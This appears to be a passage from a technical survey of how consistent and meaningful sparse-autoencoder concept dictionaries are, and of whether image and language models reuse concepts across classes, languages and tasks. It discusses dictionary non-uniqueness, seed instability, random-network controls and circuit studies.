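Every removal test starts from a concept vector, which may be one of several the method could have returned. If another run or a slightly larger dictionary would have returned a different vector for the wheel, then the effect of removing the wheel vector depends partly on the method. Pooling the classes doesn't always remove this ambiguity. In the four-patch example, it did so as long as the dictionary had only three vectors.

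### Two dictionaries for the same activations

Suppose a layer has one channel for circles and one for thin spokes. Some wheels are solid and some have spokes. Spokes appear only in wheels, and when they do, the spoke channel always activates half as strongly as the circle channel.

| Patch | Activation (circle, spokes) | Dictionary 1: wheel (1, 0), spokes (0, 1) | Dictionary 2: plain wheel (1, 0), spoked wheel (2, 1) |
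|---|---|---|---|
| Solid wheel | (4, 0) | 4 × wheel | 4 × plain wheel |
| Spoked wheel | (4, 2) | 4 × wheel + 2 × spokes | 2 × spoked wheel |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations exactly. The same wheel concept is active in both patches in dictionary 1, but the patches have no concept in common in dictionary 2. So a person could look at the same network and images and conclude either that the network reuses its wheel concept or that it doesn't.

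Any dictionary has such alternatives. If M is an invertible table with k rows and k columns, then

UW = (UM)(M⁻¹W)

so the dictionary M⁻¹W rebuilds the activations exactly as well as W does. Constraints such as non-negativity rule out most choices of M, but here both dictionaries are non-negative. A sparse autoencoder would tend towards dictionary 2, which needs only one active concept per patch. That tendency comes from the training objective and would be the same if the network's next layer read circles and spokes separately.

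### When only one dictionary fits

Squires and Ravikumar work out when a dictionary is unique, apart from the order and scale of its vectors. Suppose each activation really is a weighted sum of at most s concept vectors. Uniqueness then requires a condition on the dictionary's spark, which is the smallest number of its vectors that can cancel out to zero when given suitable non-zero weights:

spark > 2s

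The threshold is 2s because two different sets of coefficients, each with at most s active concepts, can involve up to 2s vectors between them. If both sets gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of those vectors that cancels out, which is impossible when the spark is above 2s. A dictionary with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1) has a spark of 3, because twice the first plus the second gives the third. This is high enough if only one concept can be active at a time. If two can be active, it is too low, and the spoked-wheel patch again has two descriptions.

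The theorem also assumes that all combinations of up to s concepts occur, in varying proportions. With s = 2, patches that contain wheel and paint fill one plane in activation space, and patches that contain wheel and fork fill another. The planes meet in one line, which must be the direction of the wheel. The joint fit of the four patches found a clean wheel for much the same reason, while each class fit covered only one plane. Natural images often lack this variety. For example, a muzzle rarely appears without a head.

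Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't enforce the spark condition. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking it after training, but computing the spark exactly is impractical for large dictionaries. A standard shortcut uses the largest absolute cosine μ between any two vectors:

spark ≥ 1 + 1/μ

With 32 active concepts, this would guarantee uniqueness only if μ were below 1/63, or about 0.016. But among 16,384 vectors in a layer with 2,048 channels, at least one pair must have a cosine of about 0.021 or more. The shortcut therefore can't guarantee uniqueness for any dictionary of this size, though this doesn't prove that other dictionaries fit equally well.

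Even a guarantee of uniqueness would depend on its assumptions. If only one concept may be active per patch, dictionary 2 is the unique answer for the two wheels. Independent component analysis has a different uniqueness theorem, which assumes that concepts vary independently and that at most one follows a bell curve. Each method could return a unique dictionary for the same layer, and the two dictionaries could differ. Squires and Ravikumar leave open what happens when the activations don't fit the assumed form.

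### The same data with another seed

Even without a guarantee, one can run the method again and compare the results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When they fitted about 131,000 concepts to one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% appeared in both runs. Autoencoders that directly limit the number of active concepts were less consistent between runs than ones that penalise large coefficients.

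The other 70% could be accidents of training. But the layer could also have many more usable directions than the dictionary has entries, so that each run finds a different selection. If runs picked at random from one pool of directions, an overlap of 30% would imply a pool about 3.3 times the size of the dictionary. Many runs could test this, because later runs should add fewer and fewer new concepts if the pool is fixed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but that people shouldn't read it as a complete list of the features the model uses.

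Song and colleagues (2025) reply in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that much of the instability is avoidable. They pair the concepts of two runs one to one and average the similarity of the pairs. With suitable design choices, autoencoders on language-model activations reached an average of 0.80. This is compatible with the 30%, which is a share of concepts rather than an average similarity. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half of the concepts would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7. The car wheel and the bicycle wheel in the four-patch example also have a similarity of at least 0.80, and a strict threshold would treat them as separate concepts.

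### Anchoring the dictionary to real activations

For image models, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) constrained the dictionary itself in *Archetypal SAE*. In an ordinary autoencoder, a concept vector can point anywhere. In theirs, the dictionary is

W = PA

where A holds real activations and each row of P has non-negative weights that add up to 1. (To save computation, they replace A with a smaller set of cluster centres.) Each concept vector is therefore a weighted average of activations that the network actually produced. This made dictionaries from different runs much more alike. A relaxed version, which lets each vector move a limited distance away from its average, rebuilt activations about as well as ordinary sparse autoencoders did.

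The four patches show a possible drawback of this stability. The car wheel's activation was (4, 2, 0) and the bicycle wheel's was (4, 0, 2). No average of the four patches contains circles without any paint or tube, so the strict version can't return the clean wheel (1, 0, 0), even from a joint fit. Fitted to each class with two vectors, it would return (4, 2, 0) for cars and (4, 0, 2) for bicycles on every run. The two wheels would always have a similarity of 0.8. A person might take this reliable difference as evidence that the network represents them separately, but a stable method can make the same questionable choice on every run.

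### Larger dictionaries divide concepts differently

The number of vectors also matters. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) distinguish several ways a dictionary can depart from the concepts people would name. In splitting, one concept breaks into several, so "striped belly" might become one vector for stripes and another for bellies. In absorption, the vector for a specific concept takes over some of the cases that a general concept's vector should cover, and the general vector no longer responds to them. Concepts that occur together can also merge into a single vector.

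Dictionary 2 is an example of absorption. Someone who looked at the top patches of its plain-wheel vector would probably label the vector "wheel", but it is inactive on every bicycle. If jeeps have solid wheels and bicycles have spoked ones, no wheel concept in the dictionary is active in both classes.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no dictionary size gives the network's basic concepts, with no further splitting. They moved concepts from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction because they carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Others could only replace similar concepts that were already there.

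A second autoencoder, trained on the concept vectors of the first, broke a vector for "Einstein" into vectors for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. So the concepts of a large dictionary aren't basic units either. But a concept with parts can still matter as a whole. A network might use both "Einstein" and "scientist", just as a classifier might use both wheels and spokes. The argument is therefore stronger against a single correct list of concepts than against any particular concept.

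### Are general and specific concepts active together?

If a network has concepts at several levels of generality, "bird" should be active whenever "chicken" is. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* They compared six kinds of sparse autoencoder on image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B, a small model that processes both images and text. For most of the six, they linked a general concept to a specific one if the general concept was usually active when the specific one was.

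The resulting hierarchy depended heavily on the kind of autoencoder, even with the same network:

| Autoencoder fitted to CLIP | Concepts in the hierarchy | Of these, at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a fixed number of active concepts | 2,120 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, with nested limits on active concepts | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| Explicit two-level design | 6,137 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 |

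The matching-pursuit autoencoder repeatedly picks a concept and then fits only what that concept leaves unexplained. As a result, similar concepts are rarely active together, and the linking procedure finds no links. We can't tell from the empty hierarchy whether CLIP represents birds and chickens at different levels. The explicit design, by contrast, guarantees that general and specific concepts are active together, but many of the "specific" ones turned out to be broader than the concepts above them or had no clear meaning.

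Grandien and colleagues also found a gradual form of absorption. Even when both concepts are active, the general one often becomes weaker as the specific one becomes stronger. The wheel example can show how this happens. Keep the circle at 4 and let the spokes vary from 0 to 2. With dictionary 2, a spoke strength of t gives

(4, t) = t × (2, 1) + (4 − 2t) × (1, 0)

As the spokes strengthen, the plain-wheel coefficient falls from 4 to 0, although the network's response to the circle never changes. Someone who compared coefficients would think that a bicycle wheel was less wheel-like than a plain wheel. The pattern was similar for all three image models, so Grandien and colleagues attribute it mainly to how people train sparse autoencoders.

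The numbers in the hierarchies varied little over three seeds, but that doesn't justify the paper's inference that the structures don't depend on the training run. Two runs could each put about 2,120 concepts into a hierarchy and still share only a third of them.

However, some of the groupings must come from the network. One general concept covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables, which look quite different but have the word "pool" in common. The autoencoder received only CLIP's image representations, not text, so the simplest explanation is that CLIP's training with text placed these pictures close together.

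### Comparing concepts with human labels

Human labels provide a reference that doesn't depend on the dictionary. Klotz and colleagues used bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes, such as the pattern on the belly, and everyday scenes labelled with objects. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on CLIP and DINOv2 representations of these pictures, with 128 to 4,096 concepts.

For each attribute, they first looked for the concept that best matched it, using the F1 score:

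F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a concept's images that have the attribute, and recall is the share of the attribute's images in which the concept is active. A concept that is active in half of the striped bellies and nowhere else has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.67. Adding a second concept that covers the other half would raise the F1 score to 1. Allowing up to three concepts per attribute raised scores for every kind of autoencoder, as expected if the dictionaries split attributes. More attempts also produce more matches by chance, so the score that an untrained autoencoder achieved with the same procedure was subtracted.

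A concept that matches "striped belly" may be responding to reeds, because striped birds tend to sit on them. To test this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, such as a solid belly to a striped one, and checked the edited pictures by hand. An edit scores +1 if the concepts matched to "striped" switch on and another +1 if those matched to "solid" switch off, so the average over all the pairs can be at most 2. In the everyday scenes they only removed objects, so the maximum is 1.

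Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. For the standard autoencoder on birds, the match improved up to 2,048 concepts, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, the response also fell at the largest sizes for three of the four kinds of autoencoder. The JumpReLU autoencoder, which learns a separate activation threshold for each concept, stayed fairly stable on birds. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes.

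This is a good reason to distrust the closest match in a large dictionary, but it's weaker evidence that the additional concepts aren't in the network. A large dictionary might have separate vectors for belly stripes on small and large birds, which no one has labelled. The dictionary size that best fits human labels may also produce concepts that are coarser or finer than the ones the network uses.

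### Wheels with holes in them

Most sparse autoencoders for images process each patch separately. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that this builds in the assumption that patches are independent. Shuffling a picture's patches doesn't change the training error, as long as their coefficients move with them. The objective therefore doesn't reward describing neighbouring patches of one wheel with the same concept.

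Neighbouring activations are related. In DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predicted its activation better than the same number of patches from elsewhere in the image did. Yet the concept maps from ordinary autoencoders often had holes inside an object, with neighbouring patches assigned to different concepts.

Mencattini and colleagues divide each patch's coefficients into a smooth part, which should resemble that of its neighbours, and a local part for edges and small objects. The main new term in the training objective penalises differences between the smooth coefficients s of neighbouring patches i and j:

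penalty = Σ wᵢⱼ ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²

where wᵢⱼ sets how strongly two patches are linked. Suppose a wheel covers four patches in a row. One dictionary describes all four with a single concept at strength 2, while another alternates between two concepts, also at strength 2. Both use one concept per patch, so a sparsity limit treats them alike. With all weights equal to 1, the new penalty is 0 for the single concept and 24 for the alternating pair, because each of the three borders adds 4 for each concept. (A further term encourages the local parts of neighbouring patches to differ.)

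On artificial data with known concepts, the new version recovered the concepts better in 288 of 300 settings. However, these data had the same mixture of smooth and local parts that the method assumes, so this result mainly shows that a correct assumption helps. With DINOv2, the new version's concepts better matched whole regions and things people recognise, but it reconstructed fine detail less accurately. Part of the improvement arises because the penalty directly rewards smooth regions. Still, true neighbours do predict one another, so the assumption of independence is less plausible than the new version's assumption.

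Fragmentation also makes reuse harder to measure. If a dictionary describes every wheel with an arbitrary mixture of two concepts, one of them could dominate in jeeps and the other in cabs. The two classes would then seem to use different wheel concepts, even if the network represents their wheels identically.

### What a network without training scores

Convincing concepts might come from structure in the images that survives in any network, trained or not. Heap and colleagues (2025) tested this with language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They gave the models random weights, trained sparse autoencoders on their activations, and had another language model describe each concept and predict where it would be active. The prediction scores and standard measures of reconstruction were often similar to those for trained models.

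A random network still has structure, even though it has learned nothing. It gives the same word the same random vector every time, so an autoencoder can find a concept for that word, and a description such as "the word 'river'" will predict the concept's activity very well. Similarly, a random image network probably responds consistently to blue areas or vertical edges. A concept for blue would be active in hundreds of classes and look like a good example of reuse.

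The result doesn't imply that trained networks contain only such concepts. In a later version of the paper, Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random networks and measures of how abstract a concept is. A network can have a concept for one word without learning it, but probably has to learn a concept that covers rivers in several wordings. The image equivalent would be a concept that covers a wheel seen from the front and from the side. Trained and random networks can have similar average scores despite this difference if both have many simple concepts that are easy to describe.

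Klotz and colleagues ran different controls, which answer different questions:

| Control | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|
| Untrained autoencoder on a trained network | Random directions in the trained network's activations are enough |
| Random activations | The measure needs no information from the images |
| Trained autoencoder on a random network | The score doesn't depend on what the network learned |

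They used only the first two. In both cases, their scores for matching labels dropped clearly and the response to edited images fell almost to zero, but a common measure of whether a concept's images resemble one another barely changed. Grandien and colleagues use that measure to decide whether one concept is more specific than another, so this part of their results is less certain, although they did check it against ImageNet's known hierarchy. The C²-score of Parchami-Araghi and colleagues subtracts the consistency of random image regions, but that isn't a random-network control either.

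### Another set of images, another explanation

The concepts found can also depend on the images used to examine the network. Ramaswamy examined the same network with two sets of labelled images and got two different lists of concepts for the hockey-arena class. The methods tested choose from named concepts, so the lists differed partly because a method can't choose "ice rink" if nobody labelled one. Ramaswamy also found that many labelled concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain, which makes it doubtful that the network recognises those classes by first recognising the concepts.

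Discovery without labels has a similar problem. If we add a photograph of railings, with an activation of (0, 2), to the two wheels, Dictionary 1 rebuilds it as 2 × spokes. Dictionary 2 would need 2 × spoked wheel − 4 × plain wheel, but coefficients can't be negative. One new picture therefore rules out Dictionary 2, although the network hasn't changed. If the collection has no railings or anything like them, we may find concepts that combine things the network can separate.

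The concepts in a dictionary can depend on whether it was fitted to bird photographs or to pictures of all kinds. One can check this by fitting dictionaries to two collections and comparing their concepts on a third. If a wheel concept from street scenes and one from toy catalogues have nearly the same coefficients on new pictures, the choice of images probably didn't create the concept.

### Do separately trained networks agree?

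If a concept came only from accidents in one network's training, we wouldn't expect to find it in another. Kondapaneni and colleagues developed Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts (RSVC) to check whether concepts found in one network also appear in another. For a given class, RSVC uses CRAFT to build a separate dictionary for each network. It then passes the crops used to build both dictionaries through each network and recalculates the coefficients.

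Two networks may have different numbers of channels, so their concept vectors can't be compared directly. RSVC instead tries to predict the first network's coefficients U₁ from the second network's activations A₂. It looks for weights V that

minimise (mean squared error between A₂V and U₁) + λ × (sum of the absolute weights in V)

The second term keeps most of the weights at or near zero, so the prediction uses few channels and is less likely to fit noise. The similarity of a concept is the correlation between its predicted and actual coefficients. Running the same regression on the first network's own activations gives a reference, since even these may not predict the coefficients perfectly. In one example, two networks shared a concept for a sky background, but the second represented the first network's "blue jay tail" concept poorly.

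To test whether such differences affect the first network's answers, RSVC replaces one column of U₁ with values predicted from the second network, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the first network. Kondapaneni and colleagues compare the result with what happens when the replacement values are predicted from the first network's own activations, and record how far the activations, class scores and chosen classes differ. If the blue-jay tail values predicted from the second network change the answers but those predicted from the first network don't, the difference between the networks affects decisions.

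A high correlation doesn't mean that both networks have the same concept. Suppose the first network has one wheel concept, with coefficients 4 and 2 in two images. The second has a spoked-wheel concept with coefficients 4 and 0, and a solid-wheel concept with coefficients 0 and 2. Adding the second network's coefficients predicts the first's perfectly, although only the first network has a general wheel concept. Allowing such combinations is useful when a dictionary has split a concept arbitrarily. But it means RSVC tests whether the information is available in the second network, which may not use it as one unit.

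The networks that Kondapaneni and colleagues compared were also all trained on ImageNet. If its pictures of blue jays nearly always include branches, two networks could independently learn the same mixture of bird and branch. Their agreement would count against the concept being purely an artefact of the method, but the shared pictures would explain it. Agreement between networks trained on different collections of pictures would be stronger evidence.

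### When one dictionary has to fit several networks

Some newer methods fit concepts to several networks at once. Universal sparse autoencoders (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) give each network its own encoder and dictionary. Each training step picks one network at random, calculates its coefficients for an image, and uses them to rebuild every network's activations. The coefficient for concept 12, for example, multiplies concept 12 in every dictionary, so training rewards agreement between them. Finding such agreement is therefore weaker evidence of shared concepts than a match between dictionaries fitted separately.

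*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) goes further and uses one set of vectors for all the networks. A fixed random projection first maps the activations of the image models ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2 to the same number of dimensions. One encoder then calculates concept coefficients for all three. For each concept, a learned gate between 0 and 1 sets how much of the coefficient goes to a shared dictionary and how much to a private dictionary for that network. Another term in the objective favors having the same shared concepts active at the same strength in all three networks.

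They measure reconstruction with R², which is 1 for a perfect result and 0 for always predicting the average activation:

| Method | Using the network's own coefficients | Cross-network or shared reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 0.71 | not applicable |
| Universal sparse autoencoder | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| SPARC, which activates the same concepts in every network | 0.55 | 0.41 |
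| Zhu and Luo's method | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The scores in the last column aren't directly comparable. For the universal autoencoder and SPARC, they measure how well one network's coefficients reconstruct another network's activations. Zhu and Luo instead use each network's own coefficients with the shared dictionary, which is an easier task. Their score of 0.54 shows that one set of vectors can describe three networks moderately well, but not that an image activates the same concepts in all three.

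Their retrieval test addresses this more directly. They took an image's representation in one network and searched for the same image among another network's representations of 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The search did hardly better than chance with only the random projections, but with the shared dictionary it found the right image up to about a hundred times as often. The objective rewarded alignment, but it could hardly have produced this result on separate test images if the networks' representations had been unrelated.

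Zhu and Luo also tested CLIP, which wasn't among the original three networks. They kept the encoder, the gate and the shared dictionary fixed, and trained a private dictionary and a linear layer to fit CLIP's activations to the fixed parts. The shared dictionary alone then reached an R² of about 0.5, which suggests its vectors aren't specific to the first three networks. But a trained linear layer can rotate and stretch CLIP's activations to suit whatever dictionary is used, and they don't report how well a dictionary of random vectors would do in the same test.

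Adding a network with random weights to the three trained networks would be a more demanding control. If the shared dictionary described the random network as well as the trained ones, the agreement would probably reflect colours, edges and other properties of the pictures that any network preserves. If it described only the trained networks well, that would suggest the agreement comes from something they had learned.

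Agreement between networks also doesn't show that either network reuses concepts across classes. Two networks could each have separate wheel concepts for jeeps and bicycles, and RSVC would still find a close match for each concept.

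## Do language models reuse features across languages and contexts?

The wheels of jeeps and cabs look alike, so an image model may give them similar activations without having learned much. Language is a harder test of concept reuse because words with the same meaning can look completely different, as the English word "small" and the Chinese word "小" do. If a language model uses one concept for both, it must have learned to do so.

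A language model receives a text, called a prompt, as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Each layer has one activation vector per token, so the rows of the table are tokens instead of image patches. Prompts can be grouped by language, topic or task instead of by image class. Researchers usually fit one dictionary to text of all kinds and then look at which of its concepts, called "features", are active on a particular prompt.

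### Swapping one part of a sentence

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in 2024. Each layer of such a model has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. The team's dictionary of 30 million concepts comes from a cross-layer transcoder, which works like a sparse autoencoder but predicts the outputs of the MLP blocks instead of rebuilding its own input.

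Researchers asked a language model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. For each prompt, they drew a graph of the active concepts and their effects on one another, removed the concepts with little influence on the answer, and grouped the rest by hand. The three graphs were similar. In each, concepts for smallness and for antonyms fed into a group of concepts for saying "large", while other concepts tracked the prompt's language and helped select the right word in that language.

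To test this account, they suppressed one group in the model and switched on another in its place:

| Part replaced | Replacement | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation (antonym) | Synonym concepts from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand (small) | Heat concepts from an English prompt about "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Concepts that mark another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

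In the first two rows, concepts taken from English prompts produced the right change in French and Chinese. None of the image studies ran an equivalent test, such as taking a wheel vector from jeeps and checking that it has the same effect in cabs.

However, the synonym concepts had to be six times as strong as in the prompt they came from, and the swap only began to work at about four times their original strength. Later layers evidently respond to these concepts similarly in all three languages, but the test is weaker evidence of how much those layers rely on the concepts at normal strength. The example was also selected from the successful cases, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

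Of the 27 concepts in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs. English had a special status, because the "say large" concepts often affected the English answer more directly than the French or Chinese one.

### How much do translations have in common?

To see how general this is, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics and their French and Chinese translations. For each pair of translations, they divided the number of concepts active in both by the number active in either, as in concept fidelity, and compared this overlap with that between unrelated paragraphs.

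Concepts in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were shared more widely. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap between languages than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. The two models need separate dictionaries, which may explain some of the difference.

A model trained mostly on English might share concepts across languages only because it converts everything into English first. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small models on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They measured how evenly each concept's activity was spread over the languages, using the same entropy as in FaCT's count of classes. In the 12-layer models, the spread was most even in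 the middle layers for every mixture, and also for a model trained without any English, so sharing concepts doesn't require converting to English. Harrasse and colleagues call the shared middle layers an architectural property, which seems too strong, since their four-layer model didn't show the pattern.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, studied grammar in 23 languages using Llama 3 8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya 23 8B, designed for many languages. For each language and grammatical category, such as plural number, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that detects the category from the activations of a middle layer. They then listed the 32 sparse-autoencoder concepts that most influenced each probe.

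The lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50%, or about 21 shared concepts for two lists of 32. Two random lists from a dictionary this large would usually share none. One concept was among the most influential for all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Some of the overlap has little to do with the category, though, because sets of multilingual concepts for different categories, such as past tense and plural number, also overlapped by 14% on average. The team fitted the dictionary mostly to English text, so it may lack vectors for patterns found only in other languages, although they did check that it could rebuild activations from other languages well.

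Removing every concept listed for at least two languages lowered the accuracy of Llama's probes to 61% on average, which is near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these concepts lowered it to 64%, so a small set of very general concepts carried most of the information. These results show what the probes depend on, but the model itself might use other information.

In a second experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues set a single concept to an artificially high or low value while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely changed the other categories. For some categories, changing one concept wasn't enough, and some settings produced nonsense. Some concepts with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the text the model wrote.

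*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports many concepts that are specific to one language, mostly in middle to late layers. Their activity identifies a text's language about as well as a standard language-identification tool. A model needs concepts like these because it has to answer in a particular language. Stronger evidence against sharing would be separate antonym concepts for French and Chinese, each with no effect on the other language.

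### One sum in a table, a measurement and a citation

Lindsey and colleagues also found reuse across very different topics. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one concept responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It was also active in a list of astronomical measurements, a table of costs, and a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each *Polymer* volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so predicting 1995 for volume 36 requires the same addition.

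Replacing this concept with one for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The model therefore used the concept similarly in a citation and in plain arithmetic, although the citation contains no explicit addition problem.

Its neighbours can have different effects in different contexts. In the expression (4 + 5) × 3, the concepts for 4 + 5 make the model more likely to answer "9", but they also feed the calculation that leads to 27. Other concepts, which respond to the form of the expression, strengthen that calculation. Similarly, in the middle row of the wheel table, one concept has different effects in two classes, but here we can see part of the reason.

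### When the context changes what a direction stands for

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, by Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a more troubling example. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then replayed a conversation about whether the model is conscious and checked where answers fell along the probe's direction.

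Answers about basic science stayed on the correct side. But for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), the factual answer was on the "true" side at the start, and the opposite answer was there later. This happened even though the team had trained the probe to ignore one obvious kind of reversal, an instruction to give the opposite answer to every question.

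The direction might represent something like "what this speaker would accept" rather than truth. The two match in ordinary questions and answers but not in role play. If so, the concept is stable and only its label is wrong. However, Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing activations along the direction had very different effects at different points in a conversation, so a new label might not be enough. They obtained the direction from labelled questions rather than concept discovery, but a dictionary entry labelled from its most active examples could mislead in the same way.

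### Explaining one prompt or a whole task

The counterpart of image-based discovery in language models is finding a prompt's circuit, the parts of the model that matter for that prompt. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared these circuits with circuits for whole tasks, using five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10% of the model's parts with the largest estimated effect on the answer. A task's circuit consists of the parts kept for at least half of its prompts.

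| Parts of the model | Median share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task circuit | Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons in MLP blocks | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Large components such as MLP blocks recur across a task's prompts, but they also recur in nearly every other task. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same block without sharing a concept. Individual neurons are much more specific to a task but rarely recur across its prompts. Li and Subramani tested sparse-autoencoder concepts in one model, Gemma 2 2B, and found them only slightly more consistent than neurons.

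This result is weaker evidence against a shared vocabulary than it seems, because the threshold of half the prompts excludes many concepts that a model could reuse whenever they apply. For example, a concept for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 could be active every time the model needs it and still appear in only about 2% of addition circuits, since only two of the 100 possible pairs of final digits are a 6 and a 9. A fairer test would compare prompts that require the same step. Removing the few neurons that did recur usually did much more damage than removing random neurons.

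The choice of method also makes a large difference. For the same task, two ways of estimating importance gave circuits of heads and blocks that overlapped by only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. With one of these methods, circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that some concepts recur across prompts despite the variation between them. For properties such as toxicity and sentiment, the concepts that best predicted a probe's output appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random concept in the graphs of 100 prompts. These concepts could still appear in only a minority of prompts. For example, if a random concept appears in 1% of the graphs, they would appear in 6% to 21%.

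A circuit for a whole dataset can also hide differences. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. They scored each circuit on how well it reproduced the behaviour of the full model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 1 for a match and 0 for no better than having no circuit:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
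|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit's good performance on both tasks, given in the last row, doesn't show that the model solves them in the same way. Only 28% of its connections were in both of the separate circuits, while 70% were in just one. Similarly, a dictionary fitted to several image classes can rebuild all of them well by including separate vectors for each.

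Rai and colleagues also found differences within single tasks. They varied the wording, difficulty or subject of a task and tested the circuit from one version on another. The circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, in one direction for 86 and in neither for seven. For example, a circuit for the first object in a list of boxes scored 0.93 on that position but 0.27 on the eighth. One-way transfer may mean that one circuit contains the other, so those 86 pairs aren't clear evidence of separate mechanisms.

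Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, suggest how reuse and variation fit together. They studied sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a bottle to someone, where the model should answer "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, circuits fell into two clusters according to the order of the names. The same attention head helped to produce the answer in both, but the signals that guided it differed. With one order it relied on a signal for the second item in a pair, and with the other on more general cues about repeated structure. (Another language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are tentative.)

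Franco and colleagues found that prompts in four languages, given to a multilingual model, clustered first by sentence pattern and only then by language. The languages used many of the same components, but often with different signals. They consider these results only suggestive because they cover so few languages, but the results do show that measured sharing is higher when you count components than when you compare the signals passing between them.

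### Where the comparison with images breaks

Different texts often contain the same tokens, whereas two photographs of a wheel almost never have identical pixels. A concept that recurs across English passages may therefore only track a word, which can happen even in an untrained model. Comparing passages with their translations removes most of this problem, but the two may still share names, numbers and similar spellings, so overlap between English and Chinese is better evidence of concept reuse than overlap between English and French.

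Different tokens can also make reuse look rarer than it is. Prompts about Mary and Kelly activate different concepts for the names, even if the model otherwise handles the prompts identically. A comparison of all active concepts will count this as a difference.

For images, the closest equivalent of translation is probably a photograph and a written description of the same thing. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) had already reported features in an earlier Claude model that respond to both. Words and pictures have even less in common on the surface than two languages do, so similarity between the inputs can't easily explain these features.

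These results apply only partly to image classifiers, because classifiers are trained differently. A language model has to continue texts on any subject, so it benefits from having features for size, number and tense that it can reuse in many contexts. A classifier such as ResNet-50 only has to choose a label. CLIP is probably closer to language models because it is also trained on text.

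## What result would count against a shared set of concepts?

A wheel vector that is active for both jeeps and cabs is consistent with a shared set of concepts, but it may be equally consistent with other accounts of the network. A test needs a result that the shared-concepts account predicts and the other accounts don't.

### Four rival accounts

The simplest alternative to shared concepts is that the network has a separate template for each class. A jeep template would respond to jeep wheels, jeep doors and their usual arrangement, and would share no parts with the cab template. Neural collapse would make the last layer look much like a set of such templates.

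It's also possible that no concept recurs, even within a class. The network would then combine its channels differently for every photograph, so a vector fitted to one would be useless for another. The vectors fitted to single images did vary a lot, but one vector shared across images often worked about as well.

Under other accounts, concepts do recur, but in a different form or only in some layers. A concept might be a region of activation space or a curve through it, which a single direction describes badly. Or the network might share concepts across classes in early layers and use class-specific features in later ones.

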